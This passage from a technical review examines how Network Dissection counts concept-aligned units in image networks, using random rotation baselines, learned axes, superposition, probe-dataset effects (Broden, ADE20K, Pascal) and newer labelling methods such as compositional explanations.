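In a hypothetical layer of 100 units, each unit is active at the same constant strength on its own separate 0.5% of the pixels, and each of these regions is exactly one concept. Every unit therefore has an IoU of 1, and the layer has 100 unique detectors. After a rotation Q, new unit i has the value Qᵢⱼ everywhere in region j. Its top 0.5% of pixels is the region with the largest weight, so it detects that region's concept perfectly.

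All 100 new units are still detectors, but some detect the same concept. Each one's largest weight is about equally likely to fall on any of the 100 regions, so the expected number of distinct concepts is

100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63

Duplication alone lowers the expected count of concepts by 37% in a layer with no duplicates, and by less in a layer that already has some. The conv5 layer described earlier has 99 detectors for 61 concepts. If each new unit copied the label of a random old unit, including units without a label, about 44 to 46 concepts would remain. That is a loss of roughly a quarter, so duplication alone does not explain an 80% drop.

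Suppose each unit's activation varies evenly from zero to its maximum within its region, instead of staying constant. A new unit's strongest pixels then come from several regions, because a strong activation with a moderate weight can exceed a weak activation with a large weight. For a typical row of Q, the regions of the five units with the largest weights contribute about 37%, 26%, 18%, 12% and 6% of the new unit's active pixels.

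A perfect detector would stay above the IoU cutoff after this mixing. If 37% of its active pixels stay on a concept of the same size as the active region, its IoU is 0.37 / 1.63 = 0.23. Real detectors start with a much lower IoU. If only 18% of the original unit's active pixels lie on its concept, its IoU is 0.10. After the rotation, about 0.37 × 18% = 6.7% do, and the IoU falls to 0.034, below the cutoff. In this example, a unit needs an original IoU of about 0.12 to stay above the cutoff. Overlap between the units' active regions also changes the result, since the strongest pixels of a mixture may be where several units respond at once.

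Unequal strength is another possible cause of the drop, even if each unit's activation is constant and the regions don't overlap. If ten of the 100 perfect units are ten times as strong as the rest, they will dominate nearly every mixture, and the rotated layer will detect only about 11 distinct concepts. Unlike the original count, the rotated count depends on the units' scales. The published procedure rotates the activations without equalizing their scales, so differences in scale may explain part of the 80% drop.

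The number of detector units would help distinguish these causes. Duplication and unequal strength reduce the number of distinct concepts but can leave every new unit as a detector, while graded activations push units below the cutoff. Both papers report only the number of unique detectors for the rotated layer.

### Better axes than the units

The rotation test shows that AlexNet's unit axes match more Broden concepts than random axes do. It doesn't show that they are the best axes, because a random rotation has almost no chance of producing better ones even if they exist. In 256 dimensions, a random direction has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of lying within 60 degrees of any given direction. A layer could contain hundreds of excellent directions between its units, and ten random rotations, which cover only 2,560 directions, would miss them all.

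The test also does not show that each unit has one meaning. A unit that mixes a few concepts can still pass the cutoff when a random mixture of 256 units fails. *Feature Visualization* includes a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

The rotation makes information harder to find only for methods that examine one axis at a time. Despite the drop, a method that searches for directions can find it as easily as before. If a linear classifier recognizes lamps with the weights w, then the weights Qw do the same on the rotated layer, since (Qw)·(Qf(x)) = w·f(x).

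Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for such directions with the help of labels. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter (their word for a unit) and added up the weighted filters to predict where the concept appears. Their combined mask is

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here 1[...] equals 1 where unit k is above its activation threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The combination marks the concept wherever the result exceeds 0.5. They also trained classifiers to predict only whether the concept appears in the image. Using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, they chose the best single filter and learned the weights on one part of Broden, then scored both on another part.

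The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Layer | Marking the concept's pixels | Recognizing that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The combinations outperformed the single filter by up to a factor of four for some colours. The single filter often did better where a concept had very few training images or covered less than 1% of the image. Fong and Vedaldi attribute those cases to overfitting and unstable training, so they are weak evidence that one unit fully represents the concept.

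A combination of filters can represent a concept without using the whole layer. When conv5 filters were combined to mark a concept's pixels, average performance peaked at eight filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. When they were combined to recognize that a concept is present, most categories stopped improving at around 50 filters, while scenes needed about 15. So even if "lamp" is missing from the list of unique detectors, the layer may still contain information about lamps, spread over a dozen units.

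Despite these results, a unit's IoU score gives some indication of how much the unit contributes to a concept, even when it is not a complete detector. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, filters with a higher IoU tended to have larger positive weights in the learned combination.

The gain from combining filters varies between networks, which is a more serious problem for comparing them. The gain was about two to four times for supervised networks and five to six times for self-supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks spread Broden concepts over more units. If so, the low counts for self-supervised networks understate how much they represent those concepts.

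They also found that GoogLeNet's last block was worse at marking pixels than VGG's last convolutional layer, but GoogLeNet's earlier inception4e block was better. They attribute the last block's weaker result to its coarse maps, which further supports comparing several late layers when ranking architectures.

Fitting 256 weights to labelled pixels can produce a combination of units that detects a concept the network itself never uses. Net2Vec measures what a weighted sum of a layer's units can detect, while the number of unique detectors measures how much of that single units can detect on their own.

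### Learning a rotation without labels

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, give a more direct answer to whether a layer has better axes. They learn a rotation with as many axes as the layer has units, without using concept labels. They reason that a patch of a car is not also a patch of sky or a plane, so only a few axes in a good set should respond at any one position.

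The method starts from the unit axes and adjusts them, along with a threshold, to meet several goals:

- At each position, few axes respond.
- The axes that do respond do so strongly.
- Every axis responds to at least a small share of positions.
- The line between responding and not responding is sharp.

They then label the new axes with Network Dissection and compare them with the units on images held out from Broden. They replace the fixed IoU cutoff with two scores that cover every cutoff from zero to one. One score is the sum of the IoUs of all the axes. The other sums the IoU of the best axis for each distinct concept, so it works like a count of unique detectors that doesn't depend on a cutoff.

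The learned axes scored clearly higher than the units on the unique-concept score in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and about the same in a VGG-16 with batch normalization trained on ImageNet. The scores also improved for an AlexNet and a GoogLeNet. In both the ResNet-18 and the VGG-16, the sum over all axes was higher than the sum over all units, but only when every axis was required to respond to something. Without that requirement, it was well below the sum for the units.

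The gains may not come entirely from the rotation. Doumanoglou and colleagues use learned thresholds for their new axes but the usual top 0.5% threshold for the units. The share of activations above the threshold limits the possible IoU, so the learned thresholds alone could raise some scores. Scoring both sets of axes with the same share of activations above the threshold would show how much the rotation contributes.

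If the gain holds up, a layer's count can rise without any change in the information the network represents. A low count would then sometimes mean that the concepts lie along directions that don't match single units, and the ranking of two networks could depend on whether someone first looked for those directions.

Even the best rotation may miss some concept directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues also tested a supervised method that learned 660 concept directions in layers with 512 units. It scored much higher on unique concepts, especially for ResNet-18. Its directions were nearly perpendicular on average, at 86 degrees for ResNet-18 and 88 for VGG-16, but the closest pairs were only 46 and 58 degrees apart. No rotation could include all 660, because a 512-dimensional space can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions.

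In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found a similar limit in a small test. They built 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase, and tried to recover those three properties from the filters' activations. Principal component analysis missed the angle, while independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular directions as the first method does, recovered all three. They judged the results by eye. The test also illustrates a kind of meaning that a concept count leaves out, since the angle of an edge varies continuously across several units and has no single label.

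### Superposition and privileged axes

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, and features in those directions interfere only a little if few of them are present at any one position. Each unit then helps represent several features, so mixed units would be a normal result of training.

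A serious objection to comparing networks by counting units is that the count can depend on a layer's width as well as on the concepts it represents. AlexNet's conv5 has far fewer units than Broden has concepts, so it can't give every concept its own unit, however well it represents them. A wider layer can assign separate units to more concepts. Two layers could therefore represent the same concepts while the wider one has more unique detectors. A random rotation would not reveal this, because random directions would match concepts poorly in both layers.

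But there is also a reason to expect some concepts to align with units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes "privileged" if something in the network's design treats those axes differently from others. A convolutional layer sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, which favors features that align with units, though the paper stresses that this doesn't guarantee alignment. The 80% drop is consistent with a partial effect of this kind.

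*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the idea that the activation function determines which axes are special. Its tests compare how strongly activations align with random axes, with the unit axes and with the axes determined by the activation function. The tests found clear alignment only with the activation function's axes, apart from a small peak for the unit axes. In the networks that Bau and colleagues rank, the activation function acts on each unit separately, so its axes and the unit axes are the same. In a layer where they differ, counting over units would examine the wrong directions.

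Brown and colleagues note that the main stream of values running through a transformer has no obvious operation that acts on each value separately. The 768 outputs per layer that Tětková labelled in vision transformers are probably values of this kind. A rotation test would show whether those outputs match concepts better than random mixtures of them do.

The evidence that trained image networks use superposition is less clear than the argument for it. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They clustered the layer's activations and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to each other, using an automatic measure of visual similarity. The cluster directions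 scored higher than the units, whether they used 128, 256 or 512 clusters.

Klindt and colleagues take this as consistent with superposition, but they also found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks, so training can't be the whole explanation. Clustering also groups images that produce similar activations, so it is likely to find directions whose top images look alike. The study relies on five top images, the same kind of evidence that made the rotated "head" unit look better than its IoU. It shows that directions other than units can have coherent top images, but it does not show how many Broden concepts those directions would detect.

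Researchers can also train a layer to align its axes with concepts. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a layer in which each axis corresponds to a concept chosen in advance. Training increases the values that example images of a concept produce on its axis. A high count for such a layer partly reflects this training, so it isn't comparable with the count for a layer trained without concept labels.

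### Using the rotated layer as a baseline

None of the works above proposes the rotated layer as a standard baseline for comparing networks, but the published procedure is easy to adapt for this. The count after rotation estimates how many concepts the same number of random directions would match in the same layer, with the same probe images and map size, so it is a more informative baseline than zero.

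1. Run Broden through the network once and save all activation maps of the layer, taken after negative values have become zero. At four bytes per value, this takes about 11 GB for AlexNet's conv5 and 25 GB for ResNet-152's last block.
2. Divide each unit's values by their standard deviation. This stops a few strong units from dominating the mixtures.
3. Draw a random Q as wide as the layer and multiply the values at every position by it. Don't set the negative results to zero afterwards.
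4. Compute new thresholds from the rotated values, then score and label the rotated units with exactly the same settings as the originals.
5. Repeat with at least ten matrices and report the average and the range.

Repeating step 3 without step 2 makes the result comparable with the published 80% and shows how much the units' scales matter. The network needs to process the images only once, but each new Q requires new masks and overlaps. If each rotation took as long as a complete run of the original code, ten rotations of AlexNet's conv5 would take just under seven hours.

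The following invented example shows why the baseline can change the conclusion.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors among the units | 60 | 90 |
| Average after ten rotations | 12 | 45 |
| Difference | 48 | 45 |
| Share that remains after rotation | 20% | 50% |

Network B has more concepts with a unit of their own, and the baseline doesn't change that. But the table doesn't support the claim that B's training aligned concepts with units more strongly. Half of B's count remains when random mixtures replace its units, perhaps because its wider layer has more chances to match a concept. Separate counts for each category would show whether the remaining concepts are mainly broad ones, such as colours and textures.

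The original count should still be reported, because the difference between it and the rotated count can hide most of a real result. In the idealized layer above, every unit is a perfect detector, but 63 of the 100 concepts remain after rotation, so the difference is only 37. Reporting the number of detector units in the rotated layer helps explain the lost concepts. If nearly all rotated units are still detectors, the loss comes from several units detecting the same concept. If most have lost their labels, the rotation has mixed the concepts.

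If a random rotation leaves the number of unique detectors almost unchanged, there are two possible explanations. Concepts may align no better with the layer's units than with other directions, as might happen if batch normalization had already led training to mix the units. Or the concepts may be so easy to match that almost any direction matches one. A learned rotation can help distinguish these explanations. If it finds far more unique detectors than both the units and the random mixtures, some directions in the layer do match concepts especially well, but they don't line up with its units.

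## How the choice of concept dataset changes the result

A researcher can keep a network's units fixed and replace the concepts or the labelled images. The number of unique detectors can then rise or fall, even though the network is the same.

### Missing, over-specific and merged concepts

Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden doesn't label. A unit for corners is active where walls meet, so its best match might be "wall". Suppose walls cover 20% of the pixels in images with object labels. Even if all the unit's active pixels lie on walls, its IoU for "wall" is at most 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, which is too low for the unit to be counted.

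Network Dissection can also count a unit under a questionable label. It labelled one conv4 unit in a Places AlexNet "crosswalk", while human raters described the unit as "horizontal lines". If the raters are right, the layer's count includes a concept that the unit doesn't specifically detect.

The unit for wooden stool legs mentioned earlier detects something more specific than any label in Broden. If such legs make up 3% of all chair pixels, even a perfect unit for them has an IoU of 0.03 for "chair". Broden's "leg" also covers cats' legs, so the unit's IoU for that label could be just as low.

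Merging several concepts under one label can lower the IoU of units that detect them separately. A layer might have one perfect unit for each of several dog breeds, with every breed covering the same total area. If Broden labelled each breed, every unit would add a concept to the count. With only the label "dog", each unit's IoU would be one divided by the number of breeds.

| Breeds with their own unit | Unique detectors with breed labels | IoU of each unit with "dog" | Unique detectors with "dog" only |
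|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.200 | 1 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.042 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.033 | 0 |

Finer labels can also lower the count. A unit that detects every dog perfectly scores 1 on "dog", but if the dataset replaces that label with 30 equally common breeds, the unit scores 0.033 on each and no longer counts as concept-aligned.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit, and up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane". If the dataset had separate labels for jets and propeller planes, some of those 37 units might match different labels, which would raise the count of distinct concepts. Adding labels for things that no unit responds to would not change the count.

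Few people have tried concept lists other than Broden's, partly because, as *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) points out, users of Network Dissection would have to create their own densely labelled images.

### The same units labelled with two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, avoided that work by splitting Broden. They labelled the units in the last convolutional part of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with Broden's 19,733 ADE20K images and once with its 10,103 Pascal images. Both sets have labels for objects and object parts.

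With both datasets, 123 units reached the usual IoU cutoff of 0.04. The main text reports that 60 of them (49%) received very different labels, while the appendix lists 69 (56%). The count depends on which labels one regards as similar.

| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | TV monitor | 0.193 | 0.086 |
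| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues list the labels of all 123 units in the appendix but don't count the distinct ones. There are at least 57 different ADE20K labels but only 45 different Pascal labels. With Pascal, eleven of the units are bus detectors, so together they add one concept to the count. The same eleven units have nine different ADE20K labels, including "bookcase", "tent" and "bridge". Conversely, seven units share the ADE20K label "pool table" but have seven different Pascal labels.

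The list leaves out units that pass the cutoff with only one of the datasets, so these totals are incomplete. This layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so up to 389 unlisted units could add concepts to one total or the other.

Pascal and ADE20K contain different kinds of photographs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom photographs often show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, whereas ADE20K's show the whole room. These differences change the highest IoU that a unit can reach. If dogs fill a tenth of each photograph they appear in, they cover 1.2% of Pascal's pixels and 0.05% of ADE20K's. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels can then reach an IoU of at most 0.42 for "dog" on Pascal and 0.10 on ADE20K.

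The standard procedure sets each unit's activation threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations across the dataset exceed it, so changing the images also changes the threshold. If the new images contain few buses, a bus unit's threshold drops, and the top 0.5% includes activations on other things.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence with TCAV, a method that learns a direction in the layer for each concept. For 32 concepts, they learned one direction from each dataset. The directions recognized their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.09, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of this difference may be harmless, because units are correlated and quite different weightings of them can separate the same images.

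### Whether the units respond to both concepts

A polysemantic unit could respond to both pool tables and horses, so its label could depend on the dataset. To test this explanation, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the 69 units whose labels differed greatly between datasets and scored each one on the other dataset's concept as well. Only seven units exceeded 0.04 for both concepts on the same dataset. One was unit 383, which scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" on ADE20K. The researchers conclude that polysemantic units don't explain the label changes.

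The scores are too weak for that conclusion, because a rare concept gets a low IoU even from a unit that responds to it reliably. On ADE20K, unit 239 scores only 0.011 for "horse". Suppose horses cover 0.01% of ADE20K's pixels and the unit marks half of them. With an active share of 0.5%, its IoU is

0.00005 / (0.005 + 0.0001 − 0.00005) ≈ 0.010

A unit that marks half of all horse pixels could therefore look as if it had nothing to do with horses.

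Differences in naming cause another problem. For 18 of the 69 units, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 have an ADE20K score of 0.0 for that label. But ADE20K's names for these objects are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". The zeros probably mean that the Pascal name was missing from the ADE20K list, so they don't show whether the units respond to buses, airplanes and trains.

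A better check is to calculate the share of horse pixels in ADE20K that unit 239 marks. By chance it would mark about 0.5% of them, however rare horses are. If it marks far more than that, "pool table" and "horse" are both partly correct descriptions of the unit, and which one is counted depends on the dataset.

### Variation within one dataset

Some labels might change even if a researcher collected a second dataset in the same way. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this variation by bootstrapping. They resampled the original probe images with replacement 100 times and relabelled units of an ImageNet ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, possibly because pixel labels add information about location.

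Bootstrapping can't show how a unit's label would change with different kinds of images. If a dataset has no images of calcifications in breast tissue, none of its resamples will either. A unit can therefore keep the same label in all 100 resamples and still get a different one with another dataset.

Yan and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a measured IoU is likely to be from its true value. They treat each image as a single observation, in which the unit is active or inactive and the concept present or absent. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

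√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. Keeping the error to at most 0.04 with 95% probability requires n of about 1,150. This is a worst-case limit for a simplified IoU, and real errors may be smaller. A small probe dataset may still give imprecise scores, because images in which the unit is inactive and the concept is absent do not add to n.

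### Concepts that are hard to learn or to use

A longer list of concepts isn't necessarily better. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the classifiers by normalized average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a concept above images without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. For example, the scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts "toilet", "shower" and "screen door" scored 39.9%, 18.8% and 9.6%, respectively.

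They argue that if "screen door" is harder to learn than "bathroom", a network is unlikely to recognize bathrooms by their screen doors. This is also a reason to doubt a unit counted as a "screen door" detector, since it may instead respond to something that often appears near screen doors.

Some concepts may score low in this comparison because the classifier saw too few examples of them, not because they are inherently difficult. Places365 has about 4,400 training images per class, whereas a concept needed only slightly more than ten examples to be included. Repeating a count with only the concepts that have, say, at least 100 images would show whether the rare ones affect the networks' ranking.

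Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can use. They showed 125 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants photographs with a list of concepts and asked which concepts were present. Participants then used explanations based on those concepts to guess which of four scenes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
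| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Of the participants, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. This limit applies to the explanation of a single prediction, so it doesn't make a layer with 80 unique detectors worse than one with 30. But a higher count doesn't guarantee that people will understand individual predictions better.

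### Evidence about the order of networks

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested Network Dissection on only one network, so their results can't show whether a different dataset would change a ranking of networks. All networks might lose or gain concepts in similar proportions, which would leave the ranking the same. No published study appears to have recounted unique detectors for the five architectures on a second probe dataset.

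The closest evidence comes from a different measure. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) calculated which parts of each image mattered most to 81 networks trained on ImageNet. They averaged the results across networks and scored each network by how closely it agreed with the average. They did this with both LIME and SmoothGrad, and also ran a user study on the five architectures that Network Dissection had ranked.

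| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-161 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by Network Dissection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| User study score | 1.625 | 1.715 | 1.585 | 1.170 | 0.840 |
| Agreement with the average, LIME | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.594 |
| Agreement with the average, SmoothGrad | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

Each of the other measures puts DenseNet slightly ahead of ResNet and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. This is good reason to think the gap between AlexNet and the top three isn't due only to Broden's labels. It also supports treating ResNet and DenseNet as tied.

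The agreement among the four rankings is weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the LIME score and accuracy across the 81 networks. AlexNet is the oldest and least accurate of the five, so it would probably come last on many measures, whether or not they were related to concepts.

### Whether Broden favours Places

The dataset matters more for the claim that training on Places gives more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. Judging by the sizes of the two parts of Broden that Ramaswamy and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the images for testing object units come from ADE20K, which consists of scenes, like Places. The higher count could therefore be an effect of scene training, or it could arise because Broden has names and suitable photographs for more of the things that a Places network learns.

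Ramaswamy and colleagues provide some evidence that ADE20K resembles Places more closely than Pascal does. They reset the last layer of their Places365 network and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. ADE20K also has almost twice as many images, which may account for part of the difference.

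The fine-tuning experiments by Zhou and colleagues don't show which explanation is right. An ImageNet network gained unique object detectors when they trained it further on Places365, but they counted those detectors with Broden. If a unit switches from detecting a dog breed to detecting waterfalls, the count can rise because another unit in that layer already matches Broden's "dog" concept, even if the old unit was just as specific as the new one.

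The 2014 labelling study is better evidence that training has an effect, because it didn't use Broden's labels and still found more object units in the scene network than in the object network. But that result compares the number of units, not the number of distinct concepts.

Counting concept-aligned units in both networks on ADE20K and Pascal separately would directly test whether the Places network's lead comes from its training or from its match with ADE20K, and it requires no new labels. The Places network should stay ahead by a similar factor on both datasets if training is responsible, but its lead should shrink or disappear on Pascal if the match is responsible. Labelling the dogs in Pascal by breed and counting again would show how many concepts are missing from the ImageNet network's count because Broden merges the breeds.

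Pascal might be biased in favour of ImageNet. Retraining the last layer of the ImageNet network on equally large samples from both collections would show which is closer to ImageNet, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for Places365.

### When a shared dataset is enough

Zhou and colleagues describe IoU as "comparable across networks" even though it depends on Broden's vocabulary. A shared but incomplete dataset can still rank networks correctly if it misses about the same proportion of each network's concepts.

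Differences in the dataset's coverage can reverse the ranking of two networks. In a simple model, a network has units for N distinct concepts and the dataset covers a share p of them, so the measured count is pN. If network A has units for 100 concepts and the dataset covers 60% of them, its count is 60. If network B has units for 120 concepts and the dataset covers 40% of them, its count is 48, so B ranks below A even though it has units for more concepts.

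Two networks with equal N can differ in their counts only because of coverage. The last column gives the coverage ratio that would by itself produce each published gap in object counts.

| Comparison | Unique object detectors | Ratio of coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet and AlexNet, both trained on ImageNet | 75 and 21 | 3.6 |
| ResNet and AlexNet, both trained on Places | 84 and 40 | 2.1 |
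| AlexNet trained on Places and on ImageNet | 40 and 21 | 1.9 |
| ResNet trained on Places and on ImageNet | 84 and 75 | 1.1 |

Coverage is probably similar for two architectures trained on the same images, because they learn to distinguish the same classes. To explain ResNet's lead over AlexNet, coverage would have to differ by a factor of two or more. A difference of only 12% would explain the gap between the two ResNets, which were trained on different data. The Places ResNet's higher object count is therefore not good evidence that scene training helped.

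The argument for a shared dataset fails when the networks are trained on images from different domains. A network trained on mammograms may have units for masses and calcifications, but Broden has no labels for either and no mammograms on which the units could respond normally. The network's count would be low and might consist mostly of textures. Comparing that count with the count for a network trained on Places would measure how much each domain resembles everyday photographs.

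Broden leaves out the concepts that matter for reading mammograms, so it wouldn't help to compare two mammogram networks on it, even though both would face the same test. A comparison within a specialized field needs a concept set from that field. For example, *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection* (Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas, 2021) builds a "Face Dictionary" of facial concepts with sample images to study networks that analyse faces.

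### Testing an order on two probe datasets

None of the studies above gives a standard test of whether a ranking stays the same when the dataset changes. The following procedure is one way to test this. ADE20K and Pascal are the obvious pair of datasets to compare for networks trained on everyday photographs.

1. Choose the two datasets before counting. If the networks have different training data, include one probe dataset that resembles each.
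2. Match the label names, so that "autobus" and "bus" are the same concept. Make one count with only the concepts that both datasets contain and another with each dataset's full list. The shared list shows the effect of the photographs, and the full lists add the effect of the vocabulary.
3. Compute new activation thresholds on each dataset and keep all other settings the same.
4. Count unique detectors separately for each category. ADE20K has scene labels and Pascal doesn't, so a total over all categories would not measure the same thing on both.
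5. Resample the images of each dataset, using the same sample for every network, and record how often the order stays the same. Saving the overlap counts for each image avoids running the networks again, provided that the thresholds stay fixed.
6. For every pair of networks, report whether the order is the same on both datasets, reversed, or too close to call.

The size of a count will usually differ between the datasets because their lists have different lengths. Only the order, and roughly the ratio, is worth comparing. Here is an invented result for two networks:

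| Category and dataset | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, ADE20K | 62 | 48 |
| Objects, Pascal | 41 | 33 |
| Parts, ADE20K | 9 | 12 |
| Parts, Pascal | 15 | 11 |

Network A has more unique object detectors on both datasets, so that result doesn't depend on which of the two the researcher uses. For parts, the network with more detectors changes with the dataset, so the comparison is undecided. Adding objects and parts together would hide this, because network A has the higher total on both datasets, 71 to 60 on ADE20K and 56 to 44 on Pascal.

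## CLIP-Dissect and other ways of labelling units without Broden

Few image collections have the pixel labels that Network Dissection needs, so most comparisons depend on Broden or parts of it. Later methods either don't need human pixel labels, allow more than one concept per unit, or replace the fixed list of concepts. Most were designed to describe units rather than count concepts, and only some give a number for ranking two networks.

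### A segmentation model in place of human labels

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) marked the concepts with a segmentation model, a separate network trained on ADE20K that predicts which object, part or material each pixel shows. Because the probe images did not need hand labelling, the researchers could test a network trained on Places365 with photographs from the same dataset.

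The IoU cutoff stays at 0.04, but the share of each unit's activations that counts as active rises from 0.5% to 1%. The units in conv5_3 of a VGG-16 match 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units in conv5_1, two layers earlier, match 70 concepts, including 28 objects and 25 parts. Both layers have 512 units, so width can't explain the difference.

These are unique detectors in the original sense, but their number can't be compared with the 2017 counts because the larger active share lets units match larger concepts and the list has about 1,800 concepts instead of 1,197. Most of the added concepts are artificial, because Bau and colleagues split each of 335 object classes into top, bottom, left and right halves to find units for parts of objects. These halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 part concepts. A unit for whole people and a unit for their upper halves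 therefore add two concepts to the count.

The segmentation model also makes mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If it misses small lamps, a unit that detects them scores lower, and if it mistakes vases for lamps, a unit that makes the same mistake scores higher. These errors probably affect two networks trained on similar images about equally, but could affect a network trained on images unlike ADE20K's more.

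The 2020 study also tested whether the units affect classification, which the count doesn't measure. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting all four to zero lowered the network's accuracy at deciding whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Units that were important for many scene classes also tended to have a higher IoU.

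### Logical combinations of concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit one concept, even if the unit responds to several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) instead labels a unit with a formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 matches "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Mu and Andreas's search starts from single concepts and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. It extends each of these by one concept, keeps the best ten again, and repeats this until the formulas reach a chosen length. This shortcut, called beam search, can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

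For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's longest formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit apparently detects sports fields in general, a concept Broden doesn't label.

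Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated although the images share a visual pattern. For example, a unit for vertical rails has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". So a formula whose words seem unrelated does not prove that a unit is polysemantic.

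A higher IoU partly results from the search itself, since a longer formula has more chances to fit. When the search uses OR to add a concept to a formula with an IoU of J, the IoU rises if the unit marks more than J / (1 + J) of the pixels that the concept adds. For J = 0.059, this is 5.6%, so a concept can enter the formula even if the unit leaves 94% of those pixels unmarked. Running the same search on a rotated layer would show how much of the gain also occurs for random mixtures of units.

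Formulas are a poor basis for counting unique detectors. If six units detect lamps, the search can give them six slightly different formulas, so the number of distinct formulas approaches the number of units. Longer formulas also let more units pass a fixed cutoff of 0.04. To compare networks, it is better to count single concepts and use the formulas to inspect what the single-concept labels miss.

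Mu and Andreas also checked whether networks are more accurate on inputs that activate units with a high IoU. The ResNet-18 was, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. Many of that network's well-explained units responded to single words such as "sleeping", which are unreliable clues, so a unit can match a concept well because the network has learned a bad shortcut.

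### Formulas over any list of concepts

Compositional explanations still require a mask for every concept, and according to *CoSy* (2024), they mainly suit convolutional units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for human-drawn masks by using an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which marks whatever concepts the user names, including ones absent from its training data.

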